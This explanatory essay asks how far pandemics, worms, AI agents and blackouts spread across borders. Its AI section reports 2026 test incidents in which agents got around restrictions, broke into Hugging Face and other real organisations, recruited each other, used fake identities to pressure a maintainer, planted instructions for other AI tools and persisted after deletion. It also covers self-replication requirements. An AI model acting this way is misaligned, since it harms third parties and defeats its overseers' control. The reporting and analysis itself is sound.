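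COVID-19 was no more contagious at first than SARS. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) estimated an R0 (the average number of people each case infects when no one is immune) of 2.57, while Fraser and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 4 for SARS in Hong Kong. At 2.57, isolating the sick can stop an outbreak only if less than 39% of transmission happens before or without symptoms, and many estimates for COVID-19 were around or above that. Many infections were also too mild for anyone to notice. Chinazzi and colleagues estimate that the authorities in mainland China outside Wuhan detected about one in four infections. By 3 March 2020 the virus had reached 72 other countries. In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that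 27.3 million more people had died by June 2024 than would have been expected without a pandemic.

The comparison suggests that whether an outbreak stays regional depends more on whether people can recognise who is infectious in time than on how deadly or even how contagious the disease is. The comparison covers only four outbreaks, though, and the responses to them also differed. SARS would probably have spread much further if governments had responded as slowly as they did to Ebola.

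### How much time a travel cut buys

If governments can't stop an outbreak at its source, they can try to keep it out. Suppose the number of infected people who travel abroad doubles every T days, in step with the epidemic at home, and a government cuts travel by a share c. The number of arrivals falls at once to 1 − c of what it was, but it goes on doubling. It returns to its old level after a delay d, where 2^(d/T) = 1/(1 − c), or

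d = T × log₂(1/(1 − c))

A 90% cut in travel reduces the number of infected arrivals tenfold, and cases must double about 3.3 times to make up the difference. If cases double every 3 days, the cut delays spread to other regions by about 10 days. A 99% cut delays it by about 20 days, and each further tenfold reduction adds another 10.

| Time for cases to double | 90% cut | 99% cut | 99.9% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
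| 2 days | 7 days | 13 days | 20 days |
| 3 days | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 4.2 days (COVID-19, early 2020) | 14 days | 28 days | 42 days |
| 10 days | 33 days | 66 days | 100 days |

The formula assumes that the epidemic abroad keeps growing at the same rate and that no infection has arrived yet. If one has, the cut delays the outbreak less. The formula also fails over long periods, because an epidemic can't keep doubling once it has infected most of the local population. After that, the outcome depends on the total number of infected travellers who arrive, which is the basis of the regional reproduction number R*.

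Detailed simulations produce similar results. Chinazzi and colleagues modeled the world as more than 3,200 areas around transport hubs, using real flight data. They found that cutting travel to and from mainland China by 90% would have delayed the epidemic there by no more than two weeks if transmission stayed the same. *Lessons from past pandemics* describes a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Hong Kong, in which a 99% cut in air travel from infected regions delayed the peak by up to two weeks. Restricting land travel as well delayed it by about three and a half weeks. Neither a 90% nor a 99% cut reduced the size of the epidemic by more than 10%.

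China's closure of Wuhan on 23 January 2020 is the best-studied real attempt to hold an outbreak within one region. Chinazzi and colleagues estimate that by 22 January, about 118,000 people in the city and about 7,500 elsewhere in mainland China had caught the virus. The closure therefore delayed the epidemic in the rest of the country by only about three days. *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days of the COVID-19 epidemic in China*, by Tian and colleagues, likewise found that the restrictions came too late to stop the virus reaching 262 cities within 28 days.

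Other results imply a similar delay, though they sound more impressive. *Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) estimated that without the travel ban, there would have been 118% more cases in the following week. That is slightly more than one doubling, which corresponds to a delay of about five days.

The closure did more for other countries. About 86% of the cases that reached them from mainland China had come from Wuhan, and Chinazzi and colleagues estimate that the closure cut cases arriving from the mainland by 77% in early February. Within a few weeks, these cases were rising again as the epidemic grew in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen. Countries far from the main air routes had more time. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reports a model in which travel restrictions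 delayed the virus's arrival by about 9 days in South America and 11 in Africa.

Travel cuts are much more useful when people at the source also reduce transmission, because the outbreak then doubles more slowly. In Chinazzi and colleagues' simulations of 1 March 2020, other countries would have detected 170 imported cases a day with a 40% cut in travel. Raising the cut to 90% would have lowered that to 35, while keeping it at 40% and reducing transmission in China by a quarter would have lowered it to 26. Doing both would have lowered it to 5.

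### Islands that kept a pandemic out

Border controls can do more than delay an outbreak if they stop almost every infection, and a few places have managed that. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa quarantined arriving ships for five days from 23 November. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) found that the virus didn't arrive until 1920 and that the territory, with about 8,000 people, recorded no deaths from it. Western Samoa, a short sea journey away, had no such protection and lost between 19% and 22% of its population, which McLeod and colleagues describe as the worst death rate of any country or territory in the pandemic.

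Australia, Tasmania and New Caledonia also delayed the virus by quarantining all arrivals for seven days, whether or not they were ill. Fiji and Tahiti let passengers without symptoms land, and the virus got in, as one would expect with a disease that spreads before people feel sick. Delay seems to have saved lives even where influenza eventually arrived. Tasmania kept it out until August 1919, and its death rate of 0.81 per 1,000 people was among the lowest recorded anywhere. New Zealand, which had no systematic border control, lost 7.4 per 1,000.

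These are a few remote places with little shipping. McLeod and colleagues note that immunity, poverty and crowding may explain some of the differences in deaths, and that the records are too poor to check. Quarantine failed in most other countries that tried it in 1918. *Back to the Future* attributes this to governments acting after the virus had arrived, or to infected people entering before they had symptoms. Fewer places are remote now. By 2009, commercial airlines reached every Pacific island territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*.

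COVID-19 was a larger test. Boyd and colleagues compared age-adjusted excess deaths in 193 countries and similar jurisdictions during 2020 and 2021. Islands averaged 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, and non-islands averaged 194.3. Five governments explicitly aimed to keep the virus out or eliminate it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. They averaged 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected. New Zealand's total deaths stayed below the expected level until April 2023, more than a year after it reopened. By then, most of its people had been vaccinated.

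It is harder to tell how much of this was due to border closures. Among islands that imposed the strictest closure, those that kept it longer had fewer excess deaths, but there was no clear relationship among other countries. The relationship among islands also weakened when Boyd and colleagues adjusted for government corruption, which they could do for only 19 islands. Places with less corrupt governments had fewer deaths, probably because they also had better testing, quarantine and hospitals. The average death rate was 78.8 per 100,000 in countries that never fully closed, against more than 160 in those that did. Many of those that never fully closed were rich, so the comparison mixes several causes and doesn't show that closing borders is harmful. Iceland, which never closed completely, had fewer deaths than expected, while many countries that did close had far more.

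A well-run island that acts before its first case can probably keep out even a disease like COVID-19 for a year or two. A country with long land borders can probably delay it by days or weeks. China and Mongolia are partial exceptions. Both kept deaths low during 2020 and 2021 despite their long land borders, but they also used strict controls inside the country. Islands can hold out only as long as they have food, fuel and medicine.

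### What engineering and AI change

An attacker who released a pathogen in several cities at once would bypass travel barriers and start the outbreak with more cases. *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts* found that control becomes harder as initial cases increase. With 40 initial cases and an R0 of 2.5 or more, isolation and contact tracing could potentially control an outbreak only if less than 1% of transmission happened before symptoms appeared.

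Planners also can't assume that an engineered pathogen would behave like its natural relatives. SARS was controllable because patients mostly became infectious after their symptoms began, and an attacker would have no reason to preserve that trait. It is uncertain whether anyone could reliably change such traits, and a pathogen may behave differently in a population than in a laboratory. Defences that don't depend on symptoms are best because they work whether or not a disease spreads before people feel ill. They include clean indoor air, good masks, rapid tests and quarantine for all arrivals.

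AI could make deliberate outbreaks more likely by helping people who lack the necessary skills, but this would not make an outbreak spread further once it started. Advanced language models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but these tests don't measure manual skill or whether a beginner knows what to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Some novices had access to language models while others had only the internet, and independent assessors judged their work. The novices with models were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series of tasks, though they tended to get somewhat further on individual ones.

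That result is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about current ones, which are considerably more capable. There appears to be no published laboratory trial with models from 2026. The trial also tested beginners, so it can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist. Boyd and colleagues say AI may increase the risk of engineered pandemics, but they don't estimate by how much.

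AI could also help the defenders, most obviously by detecting outbreaks sooner. If cases double every 3 days, noticing an outbreak 10 days earlier means facing a tenth as many infections. This gains as much time as cutting travel by 90%, without stopping any flights. An AI system that picked up unusual patterns in hospital records or sewage samples might provide those 10 days, but they would help only if somebody acted on the warning. With COVID-19, officials in many countries had several weeks' notice and used little of it.

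Faster vaccine design would probably help less than one might expect. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took up almost all the time in between, and AI can't shorten those nearly as easily. Suppose, optimistically, that a vaccine took 100 days. A 99.9% cut in travel could protect a country for that long if cases doubled every 10 days, but for only a month if they doubled every 3 days. Faster vaccines would therefore do most to keep slow outbreaks regional, and slow outbreaks are already the easiest to contain.

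### Mirror bacteria, where borders might not help

All these calculations assume that people carry the disease from one country to another, but mirror bacteria might spread between countries without human carriers. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism made entirely of the opposite forms. No one has built one, and *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), a press release from the American genomics institute JCVI, describes the ability to build one as at least a decade away.

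In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) warned against building mirror-image organisms. Some of the paper's 38 authors had been working towards the technology. Two of the 38 later wrote in Think Global Health that such organisms could become possible within 10 to 30 years and could resist many of the mechanisms by which immune systems fight infection. Those mechanisms largely work by recognising the shapes of molecules, and mirror-image molecules would have the wrong shape.

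*The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, summarises a 300-page technical report. According to the report, mirror organisms could spread quickly across the world, fatally infect humans and drive vulnerable plant and animal species extinct. If the organisms could live in soil, water and wild animals, isolating patients would do little to contain them, and there would be no group of travellers to quarantine. Distance and open sea might delay their spread, but birds, dust, cargo and ocean currents could all carry them, so an island might be safer than a continent but still not safe.

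Sceptics can reasonably reply that nobody has seen a mirror bacterium. Most food in nature comes in the forms that ordinary life uses, so a mirror bacterium might grow too slowly outside a laboratory to compete with other microbes. Some immune defences may not depend on handedness, and a microbe that infects one person will not necessarily spread to others. Alarm about mirror organisms could also discourage useful research on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and might make longer-lasting medicines. The biological doubts affect how likely the danger is, but they offer little hope of containing it if the warning is right, because the ability to live in the environment is what would make mirror bacteria dangerous.

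The most important barrier is therefore the decision not to build mirror bacteria. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Adamala, who once worked on mirror cells herself, now fears irreversible ecological damage. Waiting to see whether the first escape stays local would be a poor test, because a few bacteria surviving in the soil could restart the spread.

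## Could self-spreading software and AI agents be held within one country?

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Unlike a pathogen, it needs no travellers to spread, and each copy takes seconds to make. Borders slow it much less than they slow a disease, because data crosses them constantly and filters often fail to recognise a new worm. Worms that have done most of their damage in one country did so because of which machines they could reach or what their authors programmed them to do.

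### Why borders barely slow a worm

The simplest worms pick internet addresses at random and try the same flaw on each. The older addressing system, which most of the internet used when these worms appeared, has about 4.3 billion addresses. If an infected computer tries *s* addresses a second, and *V* computers in the world have the flaw, then

new infections per second from one computer = s × V / 4.3 billion

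If each infected computer tries 4,000 random internet addresses a second and 75,000 computers are vulnerable, it infects another about every 14 seconds, and the number of infections doubles about every 10 seconds. Slammer, a worm that attacked database servers in January 2003, spread at close to this rate. Researchers found that its infections doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

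The formula does not include distance, so if a worm starts in a country with 5% of the world's vulnerable computers, about 95% of the first infections will be abroad. A country could filter traffic at its border, but by the same calculation as for travel cuts, a filter that blocks 99% of a worm's attempts delays it by about 6.6 doublings. That is less than a minute for Slammer and about four hours for Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled about every 37 minutes. Four hours might be long enough to warn engineers but not to fix many machines.

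Patching works better than filtering, but it must be nearly complete to stop a fast worm. If it takes an hour to disconnect an infected computer, and that computer infects another every 14 seconds, the reproduction number R is about 250. Owners would have to patch more than 99.6% of the vulnerable machines in advance to bring R below 1. If each infected computer made 10 infection attempts a second instead of 4,000, R would be about 0.6 and the worm would die out without any patching.

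### NotPetya and WannaCry

In 2017, a large share of Ukrainian businesses filed their taxes with M.E.Doc, an accounting program from a small company in Kyiv. Attackers broke into the company's systems and hid a back door in the program's updates. On 27 June, they used it to deliver the NotPetya malware. The British and American governments later attributed the attack to the Russian military.

NotPetya spread inside each victim's network through a flaw in Windows file sharing, which Microsoft had patched in March. It also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, including patched ones. It then scrambled each machine's data and displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not bring the data back. Banks, government ministries, airports and shops in Ukraine lost their computers within hours, and staff at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand. A senior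 Ukrainian official estimated that the attack wiped a tenth of all the computers in the country.

The worm reached other countries mainly through company networks. Foreign firms with Ukrainian offices used M.E.Doc there, and those offices shared networks with headquarters and branches elsewhere. Microsoft saw infections in 64 other countries on the first day. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to stop work at port terminals on several continents and reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Merck, the American drug company, lost around $870 million. In 2018 Wired reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage.

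Most of the computers NotPetya infected were in Ukraine, but much of the very large financial loss fell on other countries. By the definitions used here, it was a regional disaster, and it caused far too few deaths to count as a catastrophe. To stop the worm from spreading through Maersk, a border closure would have had to cut the company's Ukrainian office off from the rest of its network. A power cut happened to disconnect Maersk's office in Ghana before the worm arrived, and a computer there held the only surviving copy of the records the company needed to rebuild its network.

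WannaCry had struck six weeks earlier, on 12 May 2017, using the same Windows flaw. It did search random internet addresses, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health service trusts. It began to slow the same day, after Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and registered it for about ten dollars. Copies that got an answer from the address shut themselves down.

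This "kill switch" worked in every country at once because all the copies had the same built-in instruction. It did not unlock computers that WannaCry had already locked, and it couldn't protect machines that couldn't reach the address. In August 2018 a variant stopped production at several factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC after staff connected infected equipment. Defenders can't rely on a kill switch, because a worm has one only if its author left it in, whether by mistake or on purpose.

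### What limits a worm

A worm can infect only computers that have a flaw it exploits or that accept credentials it has stolen. Worms usually exploit common flaws, so their spread depends more on how widely the vulnerable software is used than on geography. WannaCry spread worldwide because it exploited a flaw in Windows, which is used worldwide.

The worm must also be able to reach those computers. NotPetya mostly stayed inside the networks of organisations it had already entered, so a firm with no connection to Ukraine was usually safe. Separating the networks of a company's offices, or keeping copies of essential records offline, can limit the damage from a worm even when nothing blocks internet traffic at the national border.

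Patches reduce the number of machines a worm can infect. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the worm struck, and one for the flaw behind Slammer about six months before. Both worms spread through machines that hadn't been patched. If a worm used a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about, no patch would exist on its first day, and defenders would have to write, test and distribute one while it spread.

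Some worms spread more widely than the damage they cause. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, infected around 100,000 computers in many countries but damaged centrifuges only at an Iranian nuclear site, because it was programmed to act only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. A worm's damage can also limit its spread. NotPetya restarted a computer within about an hour of infecting it and made it unusable, so that computer could not infect others. An attacker who wants worldwide damage could avoid this by programming the worm to spread for longer before it does any damage.

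AI could make patches less effective by finding unknown flaws faster than companies can fix them. It could also help companies find those flaws first, and which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly companies install the fixes. AI agents are systems built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps by running commands and using other software. They might also spread without a worm's fixed instructions. In July 2026, three organisations discovered that agents had attacked real systems during their tests, and their reports show how far such attacks currently go.

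### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking skills. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, and some turned to Hugging Face for information that might help them pass the test.

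Three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells.

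Most of the break-in took place over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours, they went from having access to one machine to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They also gained access to cloud accounts and the company's messaging system.

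Tampering with the files that Hugging Face distributes would have been the worst outcome for the rest of the world, since organisations in many countries download them, much as Ukrainian firms downloaded M.E.Doc. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and says checks found its published software clean. OpenAI's report describes an agent proposing a change to private source code, but the proposal was closed before it reached any released product. The damage therefore stayed within a few organisations, though the agents had come uncomfortably close to a system that could have spread it.

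Neither kind of copying in the attack resembled a worm. The agents put small control programs on Hugging Face's machines, but agents directed each step and the programs did not search for new hosts. Participation spread fastest. On 11 July, after one agent posted a method that worked, the share of message-board agents involved in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. These agents were already running and adopted a goal that others had posted, a behaviour OpenAI lists among the main causes of the incident. If agents from different companies could recruit each other in the same way, a harmful goal might cross organisations and borders without any model moving. Nearly all the July agents came from one model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, so it is unclear how easily agents from other models would do the same.

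The attack faded partly by accident. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion, and its staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data, so they ran an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on their own machines.

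OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the test, but on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the message board, but the agents built another within days.

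The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of machines there. On the same day, agents using a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain access. Deleting the agents would not have been enough to end the intrusion, because later agents could continue it even if no program had kept running in between.

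OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models and locked away their weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Six days later it found another version still running and shut that down too. OpenAI was able to end the activity everywhere by itself because the models ran on computers it controlled.

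### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into a total of three real organisations across six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest of the six dated from April. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published the report.

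Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another run, an unreleased model tried about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

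The remaining case comes closest to self-spreading software. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, aimed at a fictional company, in a public library of Python software. In the hour or so before the library's security systems removed it, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security firm that scans new packages for malware. The code sent the firm's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the firm's systems.

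The package did not copy itself, so its reach depended on how many people downloaded it. If it had published new infected packages from each system it entered, R would have depended on how many systems each package reached before removal. With 15 downloads in an hour, and perhaps one infected system in 15 with permission to publish software, R would have been around 1. This is a rough illustration, and the 15 downloads included automated scanners that publish nothing, but it suggests that quick removal matters, since ten hours online at the same rate would have meant about ten times as many downloads.

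Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out of the test or deliberately try to escape in any of these cases. But to publish the package, Claude needed an email account, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a number, all of which failed, and then found a free email provider that did not require one.

### The UK tests

On 28 July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

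In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used fake online identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused the change. If the maintainer had accepted it, users anywhere might have installed the code, and the harm would have spread by the same route as NotPetya's. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being alert.

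No model copied itself in this incident either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. An agent also planted instructions where it expected other companies' AI tools to read and obey them. That attempt failed, but unlike the recruitment on OpenAI's message board, this method could spread harm between AI systems with different owners.

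### Were the tests to blame?

Some commentators blame these incidents on careless testing. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post about the AISI case, argues that giving such agents internet access and relying on written instructions to contain them creates the conditions for misconduct, and says the attention has fed a "dystopian narrative". The developers' filters against misuse were off in all three sets of tests. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis, as saying the agent there "wasn't trying to break things".

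The tests were also badly suited to their purpose. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets in OpenAI's test could not be broken in the intended way. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, so the break-in gained them nothing. They kept attacking because they wrongly expected a stricter check.

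But faulty tasks do not explain everything. AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts so that the exercise looked unsolvable, but agents behaved similarly in other runs where they had everything they needed. At OpenAI, the restrictions were real, and the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Models also differed in Anthropic's cases, where its newest one stopped once it concluded that a target was real and an older one carried on. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

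Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR and Redwood investigators calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes "genie behavior", in which agents pursue a request in ways its author did not want. Both views are compatible with much of what the sceptics say. Better tests would probably have prevented most of these incidents, but a criminal or a careless company could run a capable model with no filters and an open connection. The incidents are therefore fairly good evidence of what agents can do when nobody stops them, but poor evidence of how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

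### Could an agent copy itself?

To spread like a worm, an AI agent would have to copy its own weights to another computer and start running there. AISI tracks the skills this would take with a set of tests called RepliBench, whose tasks include obtaining computing power independently. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

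These figures come from tests of separate component skills, which AISI runs in closed environments, often with simulated versions of services such as banks and cloud companies. AISI designed RepliBench to show that a model that fails at the components probably can't replicate, and does not claim that a model that passes them all can. If replication took five steps and an agent succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. If it could try 20 times without anyone noticing, it would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Persistence of the kind OpenAI saw in July could therefore matter as much as skill.

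The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It also had no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Its published results run only to the third quarter of 2025, and later models are considerably more capable, so its judgement about real-world conditions may be out of date. In the July 2026 incidents, agents gained access to other organisations' machines without instructions to do so, but they were pursuing test scores, so the incidents aren't evidence of spontaneous attempts to replicate.

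### What an agent needs to keep going

Computing power is the hardest requirement for a self-spreading AI agent to meet. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and could run on any vulnerable server. A large model's weights commonly take up hundreds of gigabytes, and running it takes specialised chips that most computers lack. Copying 500 gigabytes over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 11 hours. Far fewer machines could host such an agent than could host a worm, and most of them are in data centres whose operators watch for unexpected use. Smaller models would fit on more machines but would be worse at gaining access to them.

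An agent that rents its computers also needs money. If a suitable machine costs $20 an hour, a copy would have to earn about $14,600 a month to keep running, and more to pay for a second copy. Claude's failure to pay for a phone number suggests that money was still a serious obstacle in 2026. An agent could avoid the bill by hijacking machines, but an owner may notice that an expensive machine is busy.

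Credentials seem to be the easiest of the three to get. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet, and agents in the Anthropic cases obtained others through common weaknesses. Quickly replacing all the stolen credentials would limit how long an agent could keep access to a system.

The reproduction number (R) for such an agent would be the number of new copies each copy sets up per day multiplied by the days it survives. If a copy lasts 10 days and sets up a new one every 20 days, R is 0.5 and the chain dies out. If it sets up one every 5 days, R is 2, and owners would have to find copies more than twice as fast to stop the growth.

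A country with few data centres would probably host few copies, but this would not protect it, because an agent can attack a hospital from a computer on another continent. While all the copies run on one company's machines, that company can stop them worldwide, as OpenAI did. Once someone has copied the weights elsewhere, each host's owner has to remove them separately, in countries that may not cooperate. Developers of open-weight models already release the weights for anyone to copy, and OpenAI expects some of these models to match the capabilities its agents showed in July soon. A government could still shut down networks within its own borders, but this would seriously harm the people who depend on them.

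## How far would a collapse of power, cloud or software services reach?

Past power failures have been regional because electricity needs a line to cross from one country to another, and engineers know where every large line is and can disconnect it. Software failures can spread further because one company in one building can run the booking systems of airlines on five continents. Some have reached most of the world within an hour, but they have also been relatively easy to repair. A disaster that spread as widely as a software failure and took as long to repair as damaged heavy machinery would be much worse than any of these past failures.

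### How a blackout grows

A grid has to produce almost exactly as much power as its customers use at every moment. If a power station stops, the remaining generators slow down slightly and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe or 60 in North America. Voltage also has to stay within a set range. Equipment can burn out if it runs outside its limits, so automatic protection disconnects it first. This saves the equipment but passes its load to whatever is still connected.

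Suppose three power lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, together carry 2,100 MW. If a tree brings down one, the other two have to carry 1,050 MW each. One of them disconnects, and the last line then has to carry the full 2,100 MW and disconnects too. If the three lines had been carrying 1,800 MW, the other two would have carried 900 MW each and the failure would have stopped there. Operators therefore try to run a grid so that it can lose any single component without overloading another, which they call N-1 security.

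Within a synchronous area, all the generators turn in step, so a disturbance in one place affects the frequency everywhere. The area that covers most of continental Europe also includes Turkey and parts of North Africa and serves about 450 million people. In early 2018, Kosovo used more power than it generated during a dispute with Serbia. The area's average frequency fell to 49.996 Hz, and clocks that keep time from the grid fell six minutes behind, even in countries outside the dispute.

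Links between synchronous areas usually carry direct current, which lets operators send a chosen amount of power without tying the two frequencies together. If one area collapses, its neighbour loses the power it was importing, but the neighbour's generators are not pulled out of sync. In July 2012, a blackout in northern and eastern India affected about 620 million people, the most in history. Southern India kept its power because only direct-current links joined it to the rest of the country. Engineers connected it synchronously at the end of 2013, so all of India's 1.4 billion people now share one synchronous area. This makes everyday shortages easier to cover, but it also means a single blackout could spread further.

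Most blackouts stop well before the edge of the grid they start in. When two parts of a grid fall out of step, protection equipment disconnects the lines between them, and a part that still has enough generation can keep running on its own. The disturbance also weakens as it spreads over more lines and generators.

### North America, 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) dates the first computer failures at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, to 14:14. The alarm software had stopped working, so staff didn't know that lines were failing. Three major lines went down between 15:05 and 15:57 after touching trees, and the smaller lines around them began to fail under the extra load. At 16:05:57 another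 major line disconnected, and the failure spread beyond Ohio. By 16:12 the north-eastern grid had split into several electrical islands, some dark and some still powered.

For almost two hours, operators could have stopped the cascade by cutting power to some customers in Ohio. After that they had about six minutes, too little time for control rooms in different states to agree on a response. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the blackout was preventable.

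The cascade cut off 61,800 MW of demand in the Eastern Interconnection, a synchronous area with roughly ten times that much generating capacity. Most of the area kept its power, as did Québec, which borders Ontario but has its own synchronous area. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Few people died by the standards of a catastrophe, although Anderson and Bell later estimated that there were about 90 excess deaths in New York City.

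The fault in the alarm software was a race condition, in which two processes interfere with each other because they happen to act at the same time. FirstEnergy had bought the software from General Electric, which also supplied other utilities. The blackout reached only places with electrical connections to Ohio, but the fault existed wherever the software was installed.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

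The power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025 and left more than 55 million people without electricity. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, this was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage rather than overloaded lines or a shortage of power.

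Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth with each cycle without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

The flow of power across Europe began to oscillate at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Spanish and French operators reduced Spain's exports to France and connected more lines, which calmed the oscillations. But the load was now spread more thinly, so the voltage rose. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) notes that Spain connected 11 extra lines, which worsened the overvoltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) likewise finds that acting against oscillations can use up the margin against high voltage. The operators had followed their agreed procedure. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports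 that the grid had also passed the usual test that morning, as it was N-1 secure in the operators' calculations.

Two weaknesses left Spain poorly placed to bring the voltage down. Its wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio between useful and reactive power, so they didn't respond when the voltage changed. Staff also had to switch the shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. The collapse then took less than half a minute:

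| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Protection disconnects the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco |
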